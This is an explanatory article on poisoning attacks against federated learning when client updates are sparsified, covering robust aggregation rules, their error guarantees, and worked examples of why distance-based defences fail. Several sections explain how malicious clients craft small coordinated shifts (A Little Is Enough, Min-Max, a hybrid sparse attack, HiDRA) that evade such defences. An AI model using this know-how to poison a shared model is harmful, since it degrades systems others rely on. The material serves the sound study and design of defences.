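# Poisoning attacks on federated learning with sparsified updates, and why distance-based defences become unreliable

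## What do clients send when updates are sparsified, and what can a malicious client do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change, and sends the server that change instead of the data. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications such as word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank.

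In the basic scheme, every client sends a message as large as the model each round, which strains slow connections. One common remedy is sparsification, in which each client sends only a small part of its update, such as the one per cent of entries with the largest values. The server cannot see a client's training data, so it has no direct way to tell whether the client trained honestly. A client that deliberately sends a harmful update is carrying out a poisoning attack. Many defences compare the updates with one another and give little or no weight to those that lie far from the rest. Their designers assumed that every client sends every entry. When each client sends a different small set of entries, honest updates can also lie far apart, and attackers can now choose which entries to send.

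### One round of training

The server treats a model with d parameters as a list of d numbers. At the start of each round, it sends the current list to n clients. Each client runs the model on its own examples, measures the error with a loss function and computes the gradient, a vector that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. A step against the gradient lowers the loss. The client then sends back its update, a vector of d proposed changes to the shared model, one for each parameter. The server combines the n updates into one, usually by averaging, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

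Algorithms differ in how much a client trains before it reports and in what it sends. In FedSGD, the client takes a single gradient step and sends the gradient. In FedAvg, it usually makes several passes over its data and sends the resulting parameters. In FedOpt, it sends the difference between the new parameters and the old, and the server applies its own learning rate to the averaged difference. Subtracting the old model from the new turns a FedAvg message into an update, so the same definitions apply to all three. The choice of algorithm still matters when interpreting experiments. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers developed most model-sabotage attacks and defences on FedSGD and most backdoor ones on FedOpt, and that some papers that claim to use FedAvg actually run FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1.

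### Keeping k entries out of d

Suppose a model has five parameters and a client computes the update

(0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −0.7, 0.2).

The client may send only k = 2 of the d = 5 entries. Under top-k sparsification, it sends the entries with the largest absolute values, here 0.9 and −0.7, along with their positions, 1 and 4. This set of positions is the client's mask for the round. The server puts the two values in those positions and fills the rest with zeros, which gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0).

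Rand-k sparsification chooses positions at random, regardless of their values. If it picks positions 2 and 3, the client sends −0.1 and 0.4, the server multiplies both by d/k = 2.5, and the reconstruction is (0, −0.25, 1, 0, 0). The scaling compensates for the entries that were not sent. Each position is picked with probability 2/5, and 2/5 × 2.5 = 1, so the reconstruction equals the true update on average. In any single round, though, it can be far off. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected squared error by (d/k − 1) times the squared length of the update. For the five-entry example, that is 1.5 × 1.51, or about 2.27. At a density (k/d) of 1%, the bound is 99 times the squared length.

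Top-k loses much less in a single round. In the example it drops 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.21 out of a squared length of 1.51, about 14%, and it can never drop more than the fraction 1 − k/d, because the k largest squares make up at least k/d of the total. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, call compressors with a guarantee of this type contractive. The loss is systematic, however. A parameter whose entry is always of middling size never gets through, however many rounds pass. (The notation is a trap here: Gupta and colleagues write α for d/k, whereas for Li and colleagues α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as compression gets harsher.)

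The usual fix is error feedback, in which the client keeps what it did not send and adds it to later updates. After the top-k round above, the client still holds (0, −0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.2). Suppose its next update is (0.6, −0.1, 0.4, −0.5, 0.1). The client would send positions 1 and 4 again if it used this update alone, but adding the remainder gives (0.6, −0.2, 0.8, −0.5, 0.3), so it sends 0.6 at position 1 and 0.8 at position 3. The 0.8 combines the third parameter's gradients from both rounds. In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) credit Aji and Heafield with the method of sending the top-k entries of a gradient and treating the rest as residuals.

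Byz-DM21, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, uses a newer form of error feedback. The client and server each keep a copy of a running estimate of the client's gradient. In each round, the client smooths its gradient over past rounds, subtracts the estimate, and sends the top-k entries of the difference. Suppose the estimate is (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0) and the smoothed gradient is (0.6, −0.1, 0.4, −0.5, 0.1). The difference is (−0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), so with k = 2 the client sends −0.3 and 0.4, and both copies become (0.6, 0, 0.4, −0.7, 0). Each message is sparse, but the estimate gains nonzero entries over the rounds, and the server passes the estimate to its defence.

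Some systems select blocks of parameters instead of single entries. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, each client groups its parameters into small packs, sends whole packs and marks each one it kept with one bit. The server averages each pack only over the clients that sent it, rather than filling in zeros for the others. If one client in ten sends a change of 0.5 for a parameter and the others send nothing for it, this rule moves the parameter by the full 0.5, while a plain average with zeros in the gaps moves it by 0.05.

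### What the saving amounts to

ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, has about 270,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, a full update takes 1.08 MB. At a density of 1%, the client sends 2,700 values, which take 10.8 kB. Each value also needs a 19-bit index to identify its position among the 270,000 parameters. The indices add 6.4 kB, bringing the message to about 17 kB. This is 63 times smaller than the full update, rather than the 100 times that the density suggests, because the indices take up more than a third of the message.

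The client can instead send a bitmap with one bit per parameter. The bitmap takes 270,000 bits, or 33.75 kB, at any density, so it is smaller than a list of indices only when the client sends more than about one entry in nineteen. Gupta and colleagues cite this overhead, k indices or d bits, as one reason to let the server set a shared mask for all clients, which makes the indices unnecessary. If twenty clients each use their own mask at 1% density, upload traffic per round falls from 21.6 MB to about 344 kB. Download traffic does not change if the server still broadcasts the complete model every round, as it does in Gupta and colleagues' algorithm.

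### What a malicious client can do

The term Byzantine, for a participant that may behave arbitrarily, comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine, or malicious. They may send anything and may collude. The server is honest and assumes an upper limit on f, but does not know which clients are malicious.

The theory requires f to be less than n/2. If half of the clients were malicious, they could send updates that agree with one another, and the server could not tell from the messages which half to trust.

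Papers differ in how much they assume the attackers know. Gupta and colleagues take the worst case, in which the attackers know the server's algorithm and observe every message between the server and the honest clients. Jin and colleagues assume that attackers have no direct access to the honest clients' updates or data. Assuming more knowledge suits a proof, because a guarantee that holds against a better-informed attacker also holds against one who knows less. It is less suitable for demonstrating an attack, because an attack that requires seeing the honest updates may be hard to carry out in a real deployment.

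When updates are sparsified, a malicious client can choose the values it sends and, if clients pick their own masks, the positions of those values. The server can count the entries and reject a client that sends a dense vector instead of a sparse one, a check that Li and colleagues mention as a side benefit of compression. It cannot check whether the entries are the largest in the client's update, because it never receives the others.

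In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on all kinds of input or keep training from converging. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to work normally except on inputs that carry a trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with certain stickers for a speed-limit sign. Researchers measure untargeted attacks by the model's remaining accuracy and backdoors by the share of triggered inputs that it misclassifies as the attacker intended, and a defence can do well on one measure but badly on the other.

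Three simple attacks turn up in many experiments:

- **Label flipping.** The client trains on wrong labels. One variant turns label l into L − l − 1, where L is the number of classes, so that among the ten digits a 3 counts as a 6.
- **Gaussian noise.** The client sends random numbers from a normal distribution, or adds them to its update. The damage grows late in training, when honest updates vary less.
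- **Scaling.** The client inflates or shrinks its update. If it multiplies by n, it cancels the server's division by n, and a single client can then come close to replacing the shared model with its own.

A client that flips labels still trains and selects the entries to send as usual, so its message has the same form as an honest client's. Noise and scaling attacks change the update's values after training.

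### Rules that replace the average

Plain averaging offers no protection against a malicious client. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious client that knows the other updates can set any weighted sum of the updates to any value. If nine honest clients each propose +1 for some parameter and the tenth wants the average to be −1, it sends −19.

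A robust aggregation rule replaces the average and limits the influence of malicious clients. In the formulas below, g₁, …, gₙ are the updates, and ‖a − b‖ is the Euclidean distance between two vectors, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all d entries.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the updates that the server received. The obvious candidate would be the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding clients defeat that choice. One sends a vector far away, which drags the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other sends exactly that centre and wins. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. Client i gets the score

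s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ,

and the rule returns the update with the lowest score. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition for its use as n ≥ 2f + 3. With twenty clients Krum thus allows for eight malicious ones, where rules that need only an honest majority allow for nine.

Multi-Krum makes use of more of the honest work by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores:

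(1/m) Σ gᵢ, summed over the m clients with the lowest s(i).

Blanchard and colleagues first described a slower procedure that picks one update, removes it and repeats the selection on the rest. They left open whether the one-pass version is equally safe. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later proved a different kind of guarantee for a slightly adapted one-pass version. The guarantee holds for any f below n/2 and for up to n − f selected updates.

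The geometric median is the vector v that minimises the sum of distances to all the updates:

Σ ‖v − gᵢ‖, summed over all n clients.

The geometric median need not equal any of the clients' updates. Because it uses unsquared distances, an update a thousand units away pulls it no harder than one nearby. Zhang and colleagues discuss this rule as RFA, and one of their summary lines groups it with the coordinate-wise methods, although their formula uses Euclidean distances between whole vectors.

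The two remaining rules treat each parameter on its own. For parameter j, the coordinate-wise median returns

median of g₁(j), …, gₙ(j),

where gᵢ(j) is the j-th entry of client i's update. The trimmed mean sorts these n numbers, drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

1/(n − 2f) × the sum of the remaining n − 2f values.

Krum, multi-Krum and the geometric median depend on Euclidean distance, while the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean work entry by entry. The effect on each rule of filling unsent entries with zeros is a separate question.

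An example with one parameter and seven clients shows how the rules work. Five honest clients propose 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.4, and two malicious clients both propose 9. The plain average is 3.57. Krum scores each client on its three nearest neighbours and returns 1.3. It rejects the malicious clients because each has only one neighbour nearby, and the other two are honest clients far away. Multi-Krum with m = 3 returns 1.37. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean all give 1.6; the two medians are the same in one dimension. If the attackers had sent 9,000 instead, only the plain average would have changed.

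### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare such rules with a single number, the robustness coefficient κ (kappa). Let S be any group of n − f clients, and let m be the mean of their updates. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and every such group,

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − m‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖gᵢ − m‖² over the clients in S).

The squared error of the rule is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. This bound must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which clients are honest. In the seven-client example, the honest spread is 0.1 and the median is 0.2 away from the honest mean, so its squared error is 0.04. No finite κ works for the plain average because attackers can make its error arbitrarily large without changing the honest updates.

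No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this using only zeros and ones. Suppose there are ten clients and f = 2, and eight clients send 0 while two send 1. If the eight are the honest ones, they agree completely, so the permitted error is zero and the rule must return 0. But the honest group could instead be six of the clients that sent 0 and both that sent 1. The server cannot distinguish this case from the first, so the rule still returns 0. The honest mean is now 0.25 and the spread is 0.1875, so the squared error is 0.0625, which is one third of the spread and equals f/(n − 2f).

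The table lists the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove for four rules and the values of those coefficients for twenty clients, where r stands for f/(n − 2f). For Krum, they analyse a variant that leaves out the f furthest updates, whereas the original leaves out f + 1.

| Rule | What it compares | κ | 4 of 20 malicious | 8 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (variant) | whole vectors | 6(1 + r) | 8 | 18 |
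| Geometric median | whole vectors | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | single entries | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | single entries | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 | 36 |
| Lower limit for any rule | | r | 0.33 | 2 |

These coefficients are upper bounds on the worst case, so the order of the rows does not predict which rule does best against a given attack. The rules do differ, however, when attackers are few. As f shrinks relative to n, the coefficient of the trimmed mean goes to zero, while those of Krum and both medians stay at 1/3 or more even with a single attacker. This is because one attacker can break a tie between honest clients. If half of them send −1 and half send +1, their mean is 0, but one malicious client sending +1 creates a majority, and all three rules return +1. Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces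 every update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours. This step also relies on Euclidean distance.

### Why disagreement among honest clients helps the attacker

The guarantee limits the squared error to κ times the spread of the honest updates, and the server can't control how much its clients' data differ. When the honest updates are nearly identical, a malicious update has to be close to them to have any influence, so it can do little harm. When they are scattered, a malicious update can point well away from their mean and still look like one from an honest client with unusual data, such as photographs almost entirely of lorries. The server has to tolerate such malicious updates unless it rejects everything unusual, which would also discard that honest client's contribution. If every honest update moves twice as far from the mean, the permitted squared error quadruples, even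 with the same rule and the same number of attackers.

More training does not remove this error. For gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the model the server returns at the end. This length would be zero at a minimum of the honest clients' average loss. Their bound is 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T after T rounds, where G² caps the mean squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. The 4κG² term remains however long training lasts, and no algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order than (f/n)G² for every set of losses within that cap.

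Honest clients' updates also differ by chance, because clients usually compute their gradients on small samples of their data. The original proof for Krum by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution. Even then, it requires the true gradient to exceed the typical sampling error by a factor that depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. For twenty clients, that factor is about 9.5 with four attackers and about 28 with eight. Clients can reduce the error with larger samples, but it falls only with the square root of the sample size, while the gradient itself shrinks towards zero as the model approaches an optimum. The condition therefore fails near the end of training, when attackers can pass off malicious updates as sampling error.

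The spread in all of these bounds is the spread of the vectors that the server passes to the aggregation rule. If clients have sparsified these vectors, both differences between their masks and differences in their data contribute to the spread.

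## Why is distance a weak test for poisoning in high dimensions even without sparsification?

Take the 270,000 parameters of ResNet-20 again, and let every client send its full update. Suppose each honest update equals the same vector, the centre, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry. The difference between two honest updates then has a variance of 2 in each entry, so the squared distance between them is about 540,000. A sum of so many independent terms varies little relative to its size, and about 95% of honest pairs lie within 3,000 of that figure. The honest updates are therefore all about equally far apart, and none is near the centre.

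The centre lies at a squared distance of about 270,000 from each honest update, half the 540,000 between two honest updates, because the centre contains no noise. If a malicious client sends the centre with one entry changed by t, its squared distance from each honest update is about 270,000 + t². This reaches 540,000 when t is √270,000, or about 520. The client can therefore move one parameter by about 520 standard deviations and be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other.

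If the noise in each of a model's d parameters has standard deviation σ, distance-based rules leave an attacker slack of σ√d. That is 10 standard deviations in a model with 100 parameters and about 31,600 in one with a billion. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) makes the general argument that this slack grows with the square root of d.

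Collusion allows a larger shift. Suppose four of twenty clients are malicious and send identical vectors. Krum scores each client by summing its squared distances to its 14 nearest neighbours. Each malicious client has three neighbours at distance zero, so only 11 honest clients add to its score, and the shift that passes Krum rises from 520 to about 646. The attackers also don't need to see the honest updates. If the four compute honest updates themselves and average them, the result estimates the centre with a quarter of a single update's noise variance. They can still move one entry by about 450 from there.

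The guarantees in terms of κ still hold despite this. With four of twenty clients malicious, Krum's coefficient is 8, and the bound allows an error of more than 1,400 standard deviations in this example because it sums the spread of the honest updates over all 270,000 entries.

Clients can reduce the noise, and therefore the slack, by using momentum, which means sending a running average of their gradients over past rounds. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) sets the weight on the past to 0.9. If the noise is independent from round to round, that setting cuts its standard deviation to 23% of its original value and the slack from 520 to about 119 of the original standard deviations, though the slack still grows with √d.

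### Bulyan, and what it leaves open

A rule that checks each entry separately can easily detect a shift of 520 standard deviations in one entry. Bulyan, the fix proposed by El Mhamdi et al., adds such a check. The server first picks n − 2f candidates with a rule such as multi-Krum, then applies the trimmed mean to each entry of the candidates. With twenty clients and f = 4, twelve candidates remain, and in each entry the server drops the four highest and four lowest values and averages the other four. A malicious update with one huge entry may pass the first stage, but the second stage discards that entry.

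However, Bulyan tolerates fewer malicious clients and only works when they make up less than a quarter of the total. With five malicious clients among twenty, the first stage leaves ten candidates and the second would drop all ten values.

The attacker can also use the room left under the distance threshold by spreading a change across every entry, so that no entry looks unusual. Shifting every entry by one standard deviation adds 270,000 to the squared distance (in units of variance), about the same as shifting a single entry by 520 standard deviations.

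### Small shifts in every entry

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg built an attack on small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest updates separately for each entry. Every malicious client then sends μ − zσ in that entry. The attacker takes the largest z that satisfies

φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − f),

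where φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

The formula comes from the number of clients needed for a majority, which is 13 out of 25. Five malicious clients therefore need eight honest ones whose values lie even further out in the same direction, and then the median falls on the malicious value. Eight of the twenty honest clients are 40%, and 40% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so z is about 0.25. This shift uses 0.25², or about 6%, of the slack. Each malicious update then lies closer to every honest update than the honest updates lie to one another.

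The damage builds up over time because the attack pushes each parameter in the same direction every round, while the noise in honest clients' updates changes sign from round to round and largely cancels.

Özfatura and colleagues measured how far z can rise before defences detect the attack. They trained a ResNet-20, which has about 700,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The data was spread evenly across 25 clients, five of them malicious. Without an attack, the model reached 88.5% accuracy. Multi-Krum accepted every malicious update at z = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and accuracy fell to 56%, 45% and 45%. At z = 1.5 it rejected all of them, and accuracy returned to 87%.

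The slack calculation correctly predicts the z at which Krum's choice switches between malicious and honest updates. Each of five identical malicious updates has 14 honest neighbours in its Krum score, each at a squared distance of (1 + z²) times the noise of one update. An honest client has 18 neighbours, each at twice that noise. The two scores are equal when z is about 1.25, whatever the number of parameters.

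Bulyan did worse than multi-Krum at z = 1, with an accuracy of 33%, although its second stage kept only 29% of the malicious entries. This was partly because its first stage removed ten of the 20 honest clients and none of the five malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from a fifth to a third.

Malicious values do harm even when the coordinate-wise median discards them. At z = 1 and above, the median was never a malicious value, yet accuracy stayed between 47% and 50%. When five of the 25 values are malicious and very low, the median is the eighth-lowest honest value. With normal noise, this lies about 0.3 standard deviations below the honest mean. Increasing z doesn't lower the median further, which fits the nearly flat accuracy.

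Limiting the length of updates does not solve the problem. Centred clipping pulls any update that is too far from the previous round's aggregate back to a fixed radius around it. Model accuracy under this defence fell from 82% at z = 0.25 to 50% at z = 1 and z = 1.5. Clipping shortened the malicious shift but kept its direction, which was almost the same in consecutive rounds.

Other attacks choose the shift based on the distances between updates. In the Min-Max attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker searches for the largest shift that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. With independent noise, this limit allows a shift of up to σ√d. Min-Sum applies the same idea to the sum of squared distances.

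The shift can also point against the honest mean, as in inner product manipulation. In the worked example, the exact reverse of the centre fits within the slack if the centre has length at most 260, meaning its typical entry is at most half the noise. This condition is easier to meet late in training, when gradients shrink. Experimental results are mixed. When Özfatura and colleagues had the attackers send 0.4 times the reversed mean, accuracy fell only to 84% under multi-Krum but to about 55% under the coordinate-wise median.

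### A larger shift where the network is sensitive

Distance gives every parameter the same weight, but changing some parameters does far more damage than changing others by the same amount. The hybrid sparse attack of Özfatura and colleagues exploits this. "Sparse" here refers to the part of the update that the attackers shift strongly; all clients still send full updates.

The attackers first choose a small set of sensitive parameters with FORCE, an algorithm developed for network pruning (the removal of unneeded weights). FORCE scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. It repeats the scoring as it removes weights and needs only a small sample of data, which the colluding clients have. The attackers target the highest-scoring weights, along with all biases and batch-normalisation parameters,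 which pruning usually leaves alone. They then shift the targets by 1.5 standard deviations and all other parameters by z standard deviations, using the z from A Little Is Enough.

This adds little distance. If 0.5% of the parameters are targets and all parameters are equally noisy, the attack uses about 7% of the slack, against 6% for A Little Is Enough. Shifting every parameter by 1.5 would use 225%. In practice, the final, fully connected layer is noisier than the rest and pruning tends to select more of its parameters, so the stronger version of the attack limits the share of that layer it targets.

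The next table gives the accuracy in per cent for that version. The GAS defence splits each update into pieces, here 1,000, before applying Krum or Bulyan. The last column is for a run in which clients held different mixtures of the ten classes.

| Defence | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Hybrid attack | Hybrid attack, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89 | 56 | 16 | 10 |
| Bulyan | 88 | 47 | 31 | 10 |
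| Geometric median | 88 | 49 | 43 | 10 |
| Centred clipping | 87 | 81 | 34 | 18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88 | 45 | 36 | 23 |
| Trimmed mean | 88 | 73 | 40 | 10 |
| GAS with Krum | 88 | 81 | 60 | 10 |
| GAS with Bulyan | 88 | 81 | 53 | 9 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so with uneven data most of the models learned nothing. Without an attack, the same defences reached 80% to 88% on uneven data.

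The multi-Krum row shows most clearly that an update's distance from the others is a poor guide to the harm it does. A uniform shift of one standard deviation used all of the slack and left accuracy at 45%, while the hybrid attack used a small part of it and left accuracy at 16%.

The defences are still of some use. Against label flipping on evenly spread data, all eight kept accuracy between 78% and 88%. The hybrid attack is not always the strongest, since Min-Sum reduced the accuracy of both versions of GAS slightly more on the same data. The figures are averages of three runs, some of which differed widely, with a spread of ±18 points for GAS with Krum. The main experiments assume that the attackers can see or accurately predict the honest updates, but in a separate test, attackers who used only their own data did about as well. None of the eight defences tests for a common direction among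 the malicious updates.

### Filters that look at direction

A distance adds up squared differences without regard to where they point. In the worked example, honest noise points in all directions, while malicious clients that send the same shift all point one way. Spectral filters search for such a direction. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the common procedure:

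- The server computes the covariance matrix of the updates and finds the direction in which they vary most.
- It compares the variance in that direction with a limit, set at about 4.5 to 9 times the largest variance it expects among honest updates.
- If the variance exceeds the limit, the server removes or down-weights the updates that lie far out in that direction, and starts again.

To use a spectral filter, the server needs an estimate of the honest variance, for example from a small clean sample, but the filter has a much better guarantee. The comparison by Choudhary and colleagues gives the worst-case error for a given largest variance. It grows with √(d·f/n) for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, but with √(f/n) for spectral filters. At 270,000 parameters, the extra factor of √d is about 520.

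The coefficient κ cannot express this difference, because it measures honest disagreement by the average squared distance from the mean. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, set out a definition with another yardstick, the operator norm of the honest covariance matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue. A rule F meets the definition with coefficient ν if

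‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − m‖² ≤ ν × (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the honest updates),

again for every group of n − f clients that could be the honest ones.

The average squared distance from the mean is the sum of the eigenvalues. If honest updates vary equally in all d directions, that sum is d times the largest eigenvalue, so replacing it with the largest eigenvalue shrinks the bound on the unsquared error by a factor of √d. If they vary in only one direction, the bound stays the same. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the known lower limits on the error come from one-dimensional examples, which cannot show any dependence on d. They cite a filter that meets the new definition with a ν of order f/(n − 2f) and does not need an estimate of the honest variance.

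With few clients, most of this gain disappears. Sixteen honest updates can differ from their mean in at most 15 directions. In the worked example, their average squared distance from the mean is about 253,000, spread almost evenly over those 15 directions. The largest eigenvalue of their covariance is therefore about 17,000, even though the underlying noise has variance 1 in every direction. The bound on the error shrinks by a factor of about 4 (√15) instead of 520.

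The filter also becomes insensitive. If four malicious clients join the sixteen and all four shift their updates by 520 in the same direction, they add a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 270,000, or 43,200. The filter's limit would be at least 4.5 × 17,000, or about 76,000, so all four would pass.

More clients make the filter more accurate but require more computation. For a model with d parameters, exact methods for finding the direction of greatest variance take on the order of d³ steps, or 2 × 10¹⁶ for ResNet-20, whose covariance matrix alone has 73 billion entries. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods need about n²d steps for n clients, or about 108 million for twenty clients, which any server can manage. But bringing the largest eigenvalue of the honest updates' covariance close to the true variance of the noise takes roughly as many clients as parameters, and with n = d the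 approximate methods also need d³ steps.

To reduce the computation, practical versions cut the updates into short chunks and filter each chunk separately. HiDRA, an attack designed by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this by pushing the result in every chunk almost as far as the filter's guarantee allows. The squared errors add up across chunks, so with 270 chunks of 1,000 entries the total error is √270, or about 16, times the error in one chunk. For chunks of a fixed size, the total error grows with √d, as it does for the weaker rules. With a fifth of the vectors corrupted, HiDRA reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several experiments, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than five points in the same setting. HiDRA assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the filter and its variance estimate.

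Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck is hard to avoid, because for a certain class of inputs, any fast aggregator with the strong guarantee would yield a fast way to approximate the direction of greatest variance. A later paper, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), nevertheless claims the first rule that combines strong error bounds with almost linear running time. It reports that the rule neutralised many existing attacks with a marginal loss of accuracy. If the result holds up, computing time is no longer a strong objection to such filters. They would still be limited in what they can detect among twenty clients, because that limit depends on the number of updates.

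### Faster distances

Distance-based rules also become slow on large models. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) speeds them up with random projection. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which shortens each update from d numbers to p, where p is much smaller than d. It then runs a rule such as Krum or the geometric median on the shortened updates to get a weight for each client, and uses these weights to average the original updates.

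The method works because random projection nearly preserves distances. For n clients, a tolerance e between 0 and 1 and a failure probability q, all squared distances between updates stay within a factor of 1 ± e, with probability at least 1 − q, if

p ≥ (18/e²) × (n + 2 ln(2/q)).

For twenty clients, a tolerance e of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the server compares vectors with p entries, where p is about 2,200, less than a hundredth of the original number. The malicious clients' part of the error bound grows by a factor of (1 + e)/(1 − e), which is 3 here. A tolerance of 0.1 lowers this factor to 1.22 but raises p to about 55,000.

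An update that lies as far from the honest ones as they lie from one another therefore still does so after projection, up to the tolerance. Zuo and colleagues suggest drawing a new matrix in each round to resist adaptive attackers. That stops an attacker from exploiting the errors of one particular matrix, but the A Little Is Enough and Min-Max attacks rely on the true distances, which every such matrix preserves.

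Projection also mixes all the entries together, so the method does not work with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge. They list Bulyan among the rules they can accelerate, but Bulyan's second stage may keep a client's value in one entry and drop it in the next, which a single weight per client cannot reproduce. A server that reduces Bulyan to such weights loses the check that catches a shift of 520 standard deviations in one parameter.

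## What does sparsification do to the distances between honest updates?

Suppose two honest clients train a model with four parameters and compute nearly the same update:

A = (0.6, −0.5, 0.6, −0.5)

B = (0.5, −0.6, 0.5, −0.6)

Each entry differs by 0.1, so the squared distance between the updates is 0.04. Under top-k sparsification with k = 2, client A sends positions 1 and 3, and client B sends positions 2 and 4. The server fills the gaps with zeros and gets (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0, −0.6). The squared distance is now 1.44, 36 times as large.

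A malicious client could take B's update and reverse every sign. The full update would be (−0.5, 0.6, −0.5, 0.6), at a squared distance of 4.84 from A, so the server could easily tell it apart from B's. After top-k, the server receives (0, 0.6, 0, 0.6), whose squared distance from A's message is 1.44, the same as B's.

### Size and direction in the distance formula

For any two vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, b⟩,

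where ⟨a, b⟩, the inner product, is the sum of a(j) × b(j) over all positions j. The first two terms depend only on how large the updates are. The inner product is the only term that depends on whether they point the same way: it grows where the entries have the same sign and falls where the signs differ. If only one of the two clients sent position j, one factor is zero and the position adds nothing. The inner product of two sparsified updates therefore comes entirely from positions in both masks.

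When two masks have no position in common, the squared distance is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which depends on the sizes of the updates but not their directions. Reversing the signs of either update does not change it, but making either update smaller reduces it. In the example, an all-zero message would have a squared distance of 0.72 from A's message, half the squared distance between A's message and that of the honest client B.

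A small overlap between masks restores some information about how similar the updates are. Suppose two sparsified updates each have length 1, and the shared positions hold a fraction s of the squared length of each. Their inner product must lie between −s and s, so their squared distance must lie between 2 − 2s and 2 + 2s. If s is 10%, that range is 1.8 to 2.2, whereas the squared distance between full updates of length 1 can range from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite).

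Even when honest clients' masks coincide, top-k can make their updates look more opposed than they are. *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (2018) gives an example with two nodes whose gradients are (−1001, 500) and (1001, 500). With k = 1, both nodes send only the first entry, and the two messages cancel. Their second entries are equal, but neither node sends it. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Here it is about −0.6 for the full gradients and −1 for the messages.

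### Expected distances under rand-k

Rand-k increases the expected squared length of an update by a factor of exactly d/k. Because of the rescaling by d/k, an entry of size x adds (d/k)²x² to the squared length with probability k/d, which is (d/k)x² on average. At a density of 1%, an update of length 1 becomes a reconstruction with an expected squared length of 100.

If each client draws its own mask, the expected inner product does not change, because the draws are independent and each reconstruction equals the true update on average. Putting the three terms together gives an expected squared distance of

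‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² + (d/k − 1)(‖gᵢ‖² + ‖gⱼ‖²).

If all clients use the same mask, as in the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, the difference between two reconstructions is the reconstruction of the difference. The expected squared distance is then

(d/k)‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖².

Two honest updates of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 have a squared distance of 0.1. At a density of 1%, separate masks raise the expected squared distance to 0.1 + 99 × 2 = 198.1, while a shared mask raises it to 10. The next table gives the expected squared distances for other pairs of updates of length 1.

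| Relation between the full updates | Full updates | Separate masks, density 50% | Separate masks, density 1% | Shared mask, density 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 2 | 198 | 0 |
| Similar (cosine 0.95) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 198.1 | 10 |
| At right angles | 2 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| Opposite | 4 | 6 | 202 | 400 |

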